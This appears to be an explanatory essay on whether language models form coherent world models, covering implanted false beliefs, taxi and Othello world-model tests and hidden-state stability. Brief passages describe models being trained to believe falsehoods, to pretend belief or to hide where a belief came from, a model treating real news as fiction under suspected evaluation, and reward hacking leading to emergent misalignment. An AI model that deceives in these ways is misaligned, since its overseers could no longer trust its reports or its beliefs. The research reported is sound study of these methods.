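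The current year is one of the facts that go out of date in a model's training data. In November 2025, the researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 before its release. The model had been trained on data through 2024 and had no internet connection. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery. It changed its answer once it was connected to current information. The LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar mistake, in which the model was editing a factual newsletter about recent events and reasoned that it must treat the text as fiction because it was set in 2025.

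An outdated year that appears in both a conversation and an editing job is better evidence of one stored belief than the same year given in response to five wordings of a question, though two anecdotes cannot establish much. The belief was also a poor inference from the model's training data. Developers normally release a model months after its training data end, so a model with data through 2024 was likely to be in use in 2025.

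## Models trained to believe a false fact

An outdated model learned its beliefs from whatever text its developers collected, so it is hard to know how often each belief appeared in that text, or in what wordings. Researchers can remove much of that uncertainty by choosing a false fact and implanting it in a model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 facts in *Believe It or Not* and tested how far each one spread into the model's other answers. They wanted to measure *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in the ordinary way.

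An implanted fact is in one respect a harder test of coherence than an outdated one, because it conflicts with other text the model was trained on. A model trained to believe that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F has also been trained on many recipes that give 350 °F. By contrast, talkie's claim that Britain governs Hong Kong agrees with nearly everything else in its training data.

### Three methods and four classes of fact

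For each false fact, Slocum and colleagues prepared a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. They then compared three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to believe it:

- *Prompting* leaves the weights alone. Claude wrote 20 standing instructions that presented the false fact as true, and the researchers kept the most convincing one.
- *Direct editing* changes the weights in one place. A method called AlphaEdit looks for the layer of the model that holds a fact and alters it so that a phrase about cake temperature leads to "450" instead of "350". Claude first broke each description into single-sentence claims, because the method can't take in a whole story.
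- *Training on synthetic documents* continues the model's original kind of training, using 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and papers that support the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact.

The facts fell into four classes, according to how badly they clashed with what the model already knew.

| Class | Number | Example | What it contradicts |
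|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariffs within days | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Some news reports |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic knowledge |

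The cake temperature belongs to the egregious class, along with the claim that honeybees can fly faster than 80 miles an hour.

### From a cake to a maintenance budget

*Generality*, the first part of belief depth, is whether a model uses the fact when nobody asks about it directly. If cakes really needed 450 °F, that would affect much more than recipes. Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of request to check:

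- *A task.* The model writes code for a smart oven, and its cake setting should be 450 °F.
- *A consequence.* The model advises on temperature safety in a commercial bakery, and should plan for hotter ovens and trays.
- *A rough estimate.* The model works out a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, Slocum and colleagues' example of a question several steps removed from the fact. Hotter ovens wear out sooner. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bakery has ten ovens costing $20,000 each, and that they last ten years at 350 °F but only eight at 450 °F. The cost of replacing them rises from $20,000 a year to $25,000.

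A habit tied to the question "At what temperature should I bake a cake?" would change none of these answers.

Prompting and synthetic documents both passed this test for most facts. In practical tasks such as writing code, models given either treatment used the false fact at a high rate, unless it was egregiously false. Direct editing mostly failed. It often changed one aspect of a fact and left the rest unchanged, and giving a smaller model up to 100 rewordings of each claim did not consistently help. But editing methods were designed for simple swaps, such as replacing Paris with Rome as the capital of France, so these many-sided stories were a hard test for them.

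The scores can be misleading. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. If 60 of 100 budgets mentioned no temperature, 36 assumed 450 °F and four assumed 350 °F, the false fact would score 90% (36 of 40), although most of the budgets did not use it. For events after the cutoff, Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events and trained the model to believe they had not happened. Even the untreated model often rated that version as more likely, so high scores on these events are weak evidence that the training had an effect.

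A translation test gives clearer evidence. The synthetic documents were all in English, but the trained models gave the false answers just as often when the questions came in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. If the models stored facts separately for each language, they would still have had the true facts in Korean. For these facts, at least, the models must have been drawing on something their languages share.

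The results on tasks and estimates may also reflect answers that the model read in its training documents rather than worked out. Slocum and colleagues changed how diverse the documents were while keeping their number at 40,000. When all 40,000 were paraphrases of a single description, the model did about as well on direct questions but used the fact much less in tasks, consequences and estimates. They conclude that varied documents force the model to connect the fact with the rest of its knowledge. However, varied documents are also more likely to contain the answers to linked questions, for example in an article about the upkeep of bakery ovens. Searching the documents for such answers would help show whether the model had read them.

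### Holding on to the fact under challenge

Someone following an instruction can use a fact without believing it, so the second part of belief depth is *robustness*, or whether the model still treats the fact as true when challenged. Slocum and colleagues tested this by warning the model that its recent training included something false and telling it to answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that stated the fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

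Prompted and edited models did badly under this pressure. Models trained on synthetic documents kept most of their false beliefs, apart from some of the egregious ones. In the Kansas example, 59% of voters actually rejected the amendment. When asked what was false in a text saying that it had passed, the prompted model gave the correct result. The model trained on documents disputed a minor detail, whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, and then repeated that the amendment had passed.

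Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the false fact and the true one partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350 °F was the common advice, but its final answer was still 450 °F.

This measures how firmly a model holds a fact, not how well the fact fits with everything else. A sensible person who has been misinformed should change their mind when shown good evidence. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the trained models' belief in the false fact fell substantially. But a search that returned the false account also strongly swayed the untreated model. Both effects probably reflect a general readiness to trust search results, and show little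 about how either model weighs evidence.

### The inverse-cube law of gravity

Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The implanted version has *r*³ in place of *r*². Doubling the distance would then cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter.

This small change would alter most of astronomy. The length of a planet's year grows as *r*^1.5 under the real law, but would grow as *r*² under the false one. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last 2.32 Earth years instead of 1.88. The slightest disturbance would also send a planet spiralling into the Sun or away from it. The false law therefore contradicts ordinary knowledge of the planets. Slocum and colleagues gave each fact a detailed background partly to settle such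 questions, including whether the Earth's year would change.

The model trained on this law used it to solve physics problems. The law even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, the model could identify the law as false.

A single consistency score would be misleading for the gravity model. Suppose the model uses the false law in four kinds of task and rejects it in a fifth. If we count pairs of tasks as Elazar and colleagues do, 6 of the 10 agree, which gives a consistency of 60%. A model that made a random error on one task would get the same score. But if the gravity model regularly uses the false law in calculations and rejects it in criticism, its answers are quite predictable, and a separate score for each kind of task would show this.

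This result doesn't fully support either side of the argument from outdated data. A habit tied to the wording of textbook problems would not have affected the estimates about distant planets, but a language model with a unified internal model should have applied the same law when criticising the text.

Perhaps training added the new law without erasing the old one, and the request determines which of them the model retrieves. There is also a less obvious explanation, in which the model has a single belief but is unsure of it. A request to find what is false in a text implies that something is. Say the model gives the cube law a probability of 80% and the square law 20%. If the square law is right, the text certainly contains an error. If the cube law is right, suppose there is only a 10% chance of an error elsewhere in the text. Once the model takes it that there is an error, the probability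 of the cube law falls to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 29%.

A model that reasons correctly from one uncertain belief could therefore use the cube law in a calculation but reject it when asked to criticize a text. To tell the two explanations apart, an examiner could ask neutrally whether the text contains any errors, and also ask what is false in a text that states the correct law.

Some correlations support the idea that the old knowledge survives. Before training, Slocum and colleagues had Llama rate the plausibility of each false fact from 1 to 10. They also measured the probability it gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. They then compared both measures with how well training instilled belief in each fact.

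| Test after training | Correlation with plausibility rating | Correlation with probability of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Choice between a true and a false answer | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Open question, after a warning about false training | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Choice between two full descriptions | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Finding what is false in a text | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The original rating is a weak predictor of how the trained model will answer a plain question, but a fairly strong predictor of whether it will spot the falsehood in a text. Training seems to have changed the model's answers more than its ability to judge the claim. The second column does not show this difference, so the evidence is only suggestive.

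*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that whether a belief changes with context probably depends mostly on its content, and less on where it came from. If so, a belief learned in ordinary training could be just as inconsistent as an implanted one.

### Acting out a belief

A model that was only pretending to believe a false fact would pass many of these tests. The LessWrong post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* makes this objection with an experiment. Its writer told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly and answer all questions accordingly. The model scored 100% on all four measures of belief from an earlier study of synthetic documents, higher than a version the writer had trained on the claim.

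The post also considers the reply that questions about belief may work well as long as nobody tells the model to pretend, just as a pregnancy test is a good test even though anyone can fake a positive result by adding hormones to the sample. But a model may take a flat statement of something implausible as a cue to pretend. Researchers who keep whichever training method scores best could then end up with the one that best teaches a model to pretend.

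Slocum and colleagues tried several ways of separating the two:

- *Scrutiny.* A model told to pretend did well on plain questions but poorly when also told to examine its own reasoning. Models trained on documents held up much better.
- *A conflict with another goal.* In scenarios where the false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model gave it much less often than the trained models did, for subtle facts and events before the cutoff.
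- *Pretending during training.* The researchers trained a model on conversations in which an instruction told it to pretend the fact was true. When they removed the instruction, the belief was gone.

The last result is the most persuasive because, if ordinary synthetic documents only taught the model to act as if it believed the fact, we would expect them to have as little lasting effect as explicitly training it to pretend. Surprisingly, labelling each document as false made little difference unless the fact was egregiously false. Telling the model to pretend prevented the belief completely in conversations but not in documents.

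The evidence on scrutiny is less clear. In the LessWrong experiment, the pretending model still scored nearly 100% after being warned that its training had included something false. Slocum and colleagues' warning also told the model to say what it "actually" believed, which may have worked as permission to stop pretending.

The LessWrong writer also tested a harmful belief, that bleach is a good sports drink, on the theory that a model only pretending to believe it would stop before endangering someone. When users said they planned to drink bleach, the highest score was only 20%, from instructing the model to pretend. A commenter pointed out that the trained model had barely learned the claim, so the experiment could not show much about the theory.

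Another test is whether a belief affects later learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted Slocum and colleagues' tests to a belief related to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Training on such cheating can produce emergent misalignment, which is bad behaviour that spreads well beyond the original task. The implanted belief did not prevent this.

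A model that makes its oven code, safety advice and budget all fit 450 °F is working out the consequences of one claim, even if it is only acting as though it believes the claim. So the objection that it may be acting matters less to the question of whether it has a unified internal picture than it first appears. Consistent answers can show that the model has such a picture available, but not that it takes the picture to be true.

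### Training on thousands of false facts

Training a model to believe false facts through synthetic documents requires a new round of training for every fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model, a version of Qwen3-8B, to believe any claim put in a marked slot at the start of its prompt. During training, each document followed the false fact it assumed. They then filled the slot with facts the model had never seen.

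An answer counted as belief only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the slot or the prompt as the source, even in the model's reasoning. On simple questions, the original model's belief rate was 0.09. Training on 100 facts raised it to 0.65 and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86, so each tenfold increase after the first 100 added about 0.1. The model had learned something more general than a list of falsehoods, although the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On false facts from two public datasets, the rate was lower but also rose with more training.

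The original model scored low partly because it often disclosed where the facts came from. In a related test, it acted on 30% of the facts, but on only 8% without disclosing the source. The trained model also abandoned the facts more easily when challenged than models trained on one fact each. It did worst on events after the training cutoff, although Slocum and colleagues had found these among the easiest to implant. Sutradhar and Roger think that a model with no prior knowledge of an event tends to name the prompt as its source.

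Sutradhar and Roger next rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the slot. This raised the score further, to the level of one-fact training on some tests. But the reward was nearly the same as the measure of belief, so the model could have learned to hide its source without believing the claim any more than before. They warn that training on a measure makes its results harder to trust. A consistency score would have the same problem if developers trained models to raise it.

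### What internal measurements add

If behaviour can mislead, researchers can look at the activity inside the model. This is the third part of belief depth. Slocum and colleagues trained a *truth probe*, a simple formula that estimates whether the model represents a statement as true:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)).

Here *h* is a list of numbers describing the activity in one layer as the model finishes reading the statement. The researchers chose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit 200 statements they already knew to be true or false. They then applied the probe to pairs of true and false statements, such as the inverse-square and inverse-cube laws. An implanted fact passed only if the probe labelled the false statement true and the true one false.

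With both prompting and synthetic documents, most false facts passed the ordinary probe, though the most egregious did not. But models abandoned the prompted beliefs when challenged, so a fact can pass the probe without the model being committed to it. On its own, the probe is not much better than questioning at distinguishing a model that believes a fact from one that is acting as if it does.

A stricter test looks for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model. They then trained a probe on these 40 facts and 20 that they had not implanted, holding out each fact in turn for testing. The probe caught the subtle and egregious falsehoods, but missed all five dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

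The misses after the cutoff are unsurprising, since the model had nothing to compare those claims with. (One of the five the paper lists, an attack on two Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, really happened.) The three earlier events are more impressive, because the model's original training data contradicted them. When the probe did catch a claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieved it, because the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a claim looked, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do.

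Sutradhar and Roger also used the *Jacobian lens*, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words it points towards. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up when the slot held a false fact. These words were prominent in the original model, but in the trained model they were about as rare as for true facts. This is a useful check on the behavioural score because the researchers had not rewarded the model for a low reading.

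But the trained models also had lower readings than the original model for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, so some of the drop may reflect a general loss of scepticism rather than belief in the particular claim. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the models believe implanted facts about their own situation, because they measured only behaviour for those facts.

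## Correct directions from an incoherent street map

A model with outdated information can give consistent answers that are wrong. A model can also answer correctly almost every time without having a coherent picture of its subject, as Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained models to give taxi directions in Manhattan, then drew the street map that the directions implied. The directions were nearly always valid, but the map contained streets that do not exist.

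### Taxi directions learned without a map

The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 junctions joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a starting junction, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north, north-west, east". The models had the same design as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They never saw a map and learned only by predicting the next turn.

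Vafa and colleagues made three sets of routes and trained a separate model on each. One set contained 2.9 million shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Another contained 31 million routes that were the shortest after the researchers had added random traffic delays. The largest contained 91 million routes that wandered randomly from junction to junction. Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

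To draw the implied map, the researchers collected 6,400 routes from the random-route model and followed each one on the real map as far as they could. When the model made an impossible turn, they added a street there, choosing the one that let them follow as many of the later turns as possible. Some of the added streets were labelled "north-west" but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. As a control, the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's impossible turns were not just occasional errors made with a correct map.

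### Histories and continuations

The test behind these conclusions applies to any *deterministic finite automaton*, a system with a finite number of states in which the current state and the move determine the next state. A taxi's state is its current junction and destination. Its history is the list of turns so far, and a continuation is a list of turns that could follow. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two histories allow exactly the same continuations if they lead to the same state, and differ in at least one continuation if they lead to different states.

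That difference may appear only many moves later, so checking the next move can miss it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. Suppose the board has 1,000 rows and a program picks columns at random. A move is illegal only if the chosen column is full, and 99.3% of possible positions, or (1000/1001)⁷, have no full columns. The program's moves are therefore almost always legal, even though it has no information about the board.

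A grid of four junctions is enough to illustrate the two measures that Vafa and colleagues propose instead. A and B are at the north-west and north-east corners, C is south of A, D is south of B, and a two-way street runs along each side of the square.

*Sequence compression* measures whether a model treats histories that lead to the same state alike. From A, "east, south" and "south, east" both take a taxi to D, where it can go north or west. A model accepts a turn if it gives it a probability of at least 1%. Suppose it accepts both turns after "east, south" but only north after "south, east". It has treated one junction as two places, so it scores 0 for this pair of histories. To score 1, it would have to accept everything after the second history that it accepted after the first. The compression score is the average over many pairs. An accuracy test could miss this mistake, because the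 model's preferred turn might be north both times, which is legal.

*Sequence distinction* measures whether a model tells different states apart. Now close the street between A and B. From either junction a taxi can only go south, so the next turn does not distinguish them. But "south, east" is possible only from A, and "south, west" only from B. The researchers look for continuations that work from both junctions until the last turn, which is legal from only one. Up to a length of four turns, there are two that pick out A: "south, east" and "south, north, south, east". Suppose that the model finds "south, east" and also proposes "south, north, east", which is impossible because it would use the closed street. Then

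recall = real differences found / all real differences = 1/2,

precision = real differences found / all differences proposed = 1/2.

### Two descriptions of one situation

"East, south" and "south, east" describe the same situation in different ways, like two paraphrases of a question, so compression is a consistency test. The examiner needs the true map to know that both routes lead to D, but then compares the model's answers only with each other. Together, the two measures closely match Kunievsky and Evans's definition of a world model, in which answers change if and only if the intent does.

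The random Connect 4 program shows why both measures are necessary. It accepts every column after every history, so its compression score is perfect but its distinction recall is zero. The baseline that gave the most common answer to every question had the same weakness.

However, recognising that two routes lead to the same junction takes more work than recognising a paraphrase. The model has to calculate where each route ends, and it may get this wrong even if it has a good map.

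### Shortest routes and random routes

The table gives the results for the three taxi models, in per cent.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
| Distinction recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 69 | 52 | 99 |
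| Valid routes, 10% detours | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The detours imitate road closures. At the 1% rate, each turn the model chooses has a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn, and the model must then continue from the new position. The shortest routes average about 38 turns, so about 1 − 0.99³⁸ = 32% of rides would include at least one detour. For the model trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to ruin most of the routes that included one.

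Random routes probably taught the models more because they pass through each junction in many different ways. Shortest routes include no recoveries from wrong turns. They also give a model little basis for distinguishing illegal turns from legal ones that waste time, since the training routes to a given destination contain neither. The random-route model was also about 17 times the size of the shortest-route model and trained on 39 times as many tokens. But size alone cannot explain the difference, because the model trained on routes with traffic was just as large, yet it had the lowest compression score and performed worst on detours.

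Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs they trap. Two models trained on lists of moves made legal moves almost every time, but the one trained on artificial games scored 98% on compression and the one trained on championship games scored 0%. With 1% random detours, the championship model's share of fully legal games fell from 100% to 66%, while the other model's was still 99%.

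They also gave large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3" give the same seating, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed all the seats, but its compression score was 21% and its distinction recall was 56%. Compression scores for the eight models tested, all now long out of date, ranged from 8% to 53%.

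### How strict the compression test is

The random-route model's compression score depends heavily on the threshold for accepting a turn. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% raised the score from about 50% to 79%, while distinction recall was still 97%. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) object in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that any such threshold is arbitrary. Vafa and colleagues tried several thresholds and other rules for accepting turns, and none gave a perfect result.

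The test is also strict. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations for each pair of histories, and a single rejected turn made the pair fail. If each continuation has 40 turns, a pair has 1,200 chances to fail, so a model that disagreed with itself at random on one turn in 1,700 would fail about half the time. The shortest-route model had a more serious problem. Its disagreements were easy to find, since it scored only 14% even when the researchers sampled ten continuations.

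People also use approximate maps. A longtime driver may sketch a city with missing streets and wrong angles and still get everywhere. Few drivers would pass a test that required perfect agreement over every route. The detour results are stronger evidence against the shortest-route model, because a driver who knows a city even roughly can usually recover from one wrong turn.

### Having a map and losing one's place

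Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the same taxi models and reached a different conclusion about the random-route model. They found a distinct pattern of activity for nearly every junction. For 99.6% of junctions, they could identify the taxi's position from this activity at least 90% of the time.

The model also used these patterns. In one experiment, the researchers subtracted the pattern for the taxi's current junction and added the pattern for another junction next to the destination. For 94% of junctions, the model then usually chose the turn that would reach the destination from the substituted junction.

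So this model represented the street map accurately but sometimes confused the taxi's current junction with another. The patterns for thousands of junctions overlap, and when the signal for the current one weakens, another can replace it. This happened mostly when the taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of rides in a test with more distant destinations, but they accounted for 57% of the illegal turns in that test. Errors caused by confusing junctions are not random, which may be why the reconstructed map looked worse than the control.

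Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of histories from the compression test, including 94 that had failed it. In every pair, the model's internal activity correctly represented both taxis at the same junction. The failures came later, during long and unusual continuations. When the researchers moved the destination farther away but kept the histories the same, compression fell from 98% to 17%. Strengthening the signal for the taxi's true position throughout the test raised compression from 52% to 69%.

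A low compression score can therefore mean either that a model lacks a unified map or that it has one and uses it unreliably. For the shortest-route model, though, the original criticism stands, because Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of its junctions. Vafa and colleagues had read the position correctly 91% of the time, but that was an average over rides, in which busy junctions may dominate. The model did have an internal compass that pointed towards the destination. This compass and some local habits were apparently enough to find the shortest route 97% of the time.

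Some of the random-route model's trouble may also have come from too little training, since Vafa and colleagues made only one pass through its routes. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained their own models for six passes because one was generally not enough. They also trained the models to predict their own next internal state, which should encourage them to keep a compact record of where they are. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a smaller model trained with this extra goal completed 78.5% of rides under the hardest detours, against 63.1% for the original. But its compression score was only 56%, and a model of the same size without the extra goal did almost as well on both tests.

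### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Ptolemaic astronomers predicted the planets' positions well from a false account of how they move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that also predicts these positions well has any single account of the forces that move the planets. They trained it on positions from 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new systems.

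They then trained the model a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, giving it only a few of the true values. A model that already used Newton's law should have needed few examples to get the rest right, but this model's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions, and repeated the search on five samples, which they called galaxies. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One contained a single mass and no distance. When the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

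I think Vafa and colleagues go too far in concluding that the model behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. Each "galaxy" was a different random selection of 1,000 predictions from the same model. If the predictions fit no simple formula, the search may well settle on a different bad one each time, so the poor force predictions are better evidence than the five formulas.

The researchers also tested three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten force values and had to fill in the remaining force values. Most of the results were poor, although such models can easily state Newton's law. This gap resembles the one between defining concepts and applying them. But the prompt called the values "outcomes" without saying they were forces, so the models had to work that out first.

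Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the original failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. The model therefore had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not calculate the distances that Newton's law requires.

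Liu and colleagues gave their own models plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What the models learned then depended on how many past positions they could see:

- *With 100 positions*, the researchers could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit from the model's internal activity almost perfectly, but the force less well. This is Kepler's picture, in which a planet follows an ellipse.
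- *With two positions*, they could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. This is Newton's picture, in which the force at each moment determines the next step.

The models that were given more positions also made more accurate predictions. A model can therefore lack Newton's law and still have a coherent picture of planetary motion. The 2025 test compares a model with one picture that the examiner chose in advance, so a model with a low score could still have a different one.

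### The board inside Othello models

The Othello research began with evidence for an internal picture of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that a small program could read the positions of the discs from the activity of a model trained only on lists of moves. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) adds that the model records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", rather than as black, white or empty. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they all learned similar features of the board.

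This fits the 98% compression score of the model trained on artificial games. The championship model is harder to explain, because the board could be read from it about as well as from the other model, yet its compression score was 0%. Information can be present in a model without the model using it consistently. Balogh and Jelasity's chess models are a clearer example, because board positions could also be read from their internal activity, but in most of the models these had no causal effect on the next move. All 24 models played some illegal moves. An opponent program that chose legal moves to provoke illegal replies succeeded in at least 97% of games against the models trained on random games.

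An Othello model may also keep only as much of the board as it needs to find legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models to draw the board, the drawings were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The taxi model likewise had similar internal patterns for junctions with the same legal turns. Even so, the Othello models had learned something useful about the board. After a little further training, a transformer that had already learned the game correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not.

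### Tracking and combining in larger models

Most of these models are small and trained for one task, so their failures may not carry over to general language models. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, October 2026) is a test that separates knowing the rules from keeping track of a situation. The prompt contains a grid of about 250 cells, the rules for changing it and a list of events, such as moving an object until it hits an obstacle. The model has to write out the final grid without tools.

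GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of six models, got the whole grid right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64. After 16 events, most of its wrong grids had at most five wrong cells. Since the prompt supplied the starting grid and the rules, these failures can't come from a missing map. In separate conversations, every model also sometimes got an earlier stage of a sequence wrong and a later stage right, so the later answer evidently did not depend on the earlier mistake.

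*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) studied how 11 open models combine relationships stated in a prompt. When told that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, the larger models could work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother, and they did just as well with invented names. The researchers then replaced the internal activity for "Beth" in the first statement with activity for "Eve", taken from a prompt about another family. The models treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, so they had stored the position in the family separately from the name that filled it.

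Qin and colleagues found that the models mostly stored each stated relationship as a separate link and joined the links when a question required it, instead of building a complete family tree in advance. Separate links can still form a unified internal model if every question draws on the same ones. But a model can make mistakes when joining them, so it may contradict itself even when every stored link is correct.

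## Internal representations of rephrased questions

Answers alone can't settle whether a model drew them from one store or several, but researchers can look inside models whose weights are public.

At each of its layers, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token in the prompt. It produces the first word of its answer from the hidden state at the last token of the question. If the model has a unified internal model of a fact, we might expect this state to stay much the same however someone phrases the question.

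### Measuring how far a fact moves

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested this on 16 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their benchmark, EpiStableBench, has 2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematics problems. They asked about each item in its original form, then changed the wording, format, surrounding context or language, which made 76,766 questions.

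The hidden states for an English question and its Chinese translation will differ partly because one is in Chinese, whatever the model knows. *Latent state stability* therefore ignores any change that affects all items alike:

1. Average the hidden states for each way of asking about an item.
2. Use the other items to estimate how that way of asking shifts hidden states in general, and undo the shift.
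3. Measure the distance from the result to the state for the original question.
4. Divide by the usual distance between different items of the same kind, such as the capitals of two countries.

If the result is *d*, the stability score is 1/(1 + *d*). In the invented example below, each hidden state has only two numbers, and translation into Chinese usually adds 10 to the first.

| | Capital of France | Capital of Canada |
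|---|---|---|
| Original question | (2, 1) | (6, 1) |
| Average of the Chinese versions | (12, 2) | (16, 5) |
| After undoing the common shift | (2, 2) | (6, 5) |
| Distance from the original | 1 | 4 |
| Divided by the usual distance of 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Stability | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The state for Canada is now as far from its original position as the state for another country would normally be. Real hidden states are much longer lists, and the correction can rotate and rescale them as well as shift them.

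Shi and colleagues take the median of *d* over the four kinds of change and average it over the last quarter of the layers. With the median, a fact that the model loses only in translation could count as very stable. If *d* is 0.1 for wording, format and context but 2 for translation, the median is still 0.1 and the score is 0.91.

Their second measure, *knowledge topology stability*, applies to a whole group of items. Suppose that in the original questions, the states for France and Belgium are closest together, those for France and Canada are farther apart, and those for Belgium and Canada are farthest apart. The measure is 1 if the distances keep exactly this order when the questions change, and about 0 if the new order is unrelated to the original.

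Correcting for common shifts removed 93% to 96% of the squared movement in the models Shi and colleagues checked. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, likewise found that the template around a question usually influenced the scores for possible next words more than the question did. They also found that the internal states for prompts with the same meaning grew farther apart from layer to layer, and that forcing these states together at one layer made the output less sensitive to wording. But a large distance between two states need not mean that the model has two beliefs, because most of that distance may come from a shift common to every question.

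### Stability and later answers

To test whether stability predicts behaviour, Shi and colleagues took items that a model answered correctly in their original form. They calculated stability from three kinds of change and measured accuracy on a fourth, such as translation. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the fourth kind was 83.8% for items with stable states and 66.3% for items with unstable states. On the second measure, the figures were 90.1% for stable groups and 65.8% for unstable groups.

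These correlations could arise because some facts are better known than others. A fact that the training text repeats in many forms will probably have a stable state and also be easy to recall. The comparison of groups has another problem, because some kinds of fact may be easier than others.

Stability also adds little to predictions of failure based on the output alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, a predictor that used only features of the output scored 0.715, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding latent state stability raised the score to 0.717, and adding both measures raised it to 0.733.

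Larger and more accurate models did not always have more stable states. In two of the four families, the largest model's states were less stable than those of the second-largest.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Latent state stability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 78.4 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 81.1 | 0.480 |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 70.9 | 0.606 |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion | 75.5 | 0.532 |
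| Llama 3, 8 billion | 56.5 | 0.646 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 77.8 | 0.666 |

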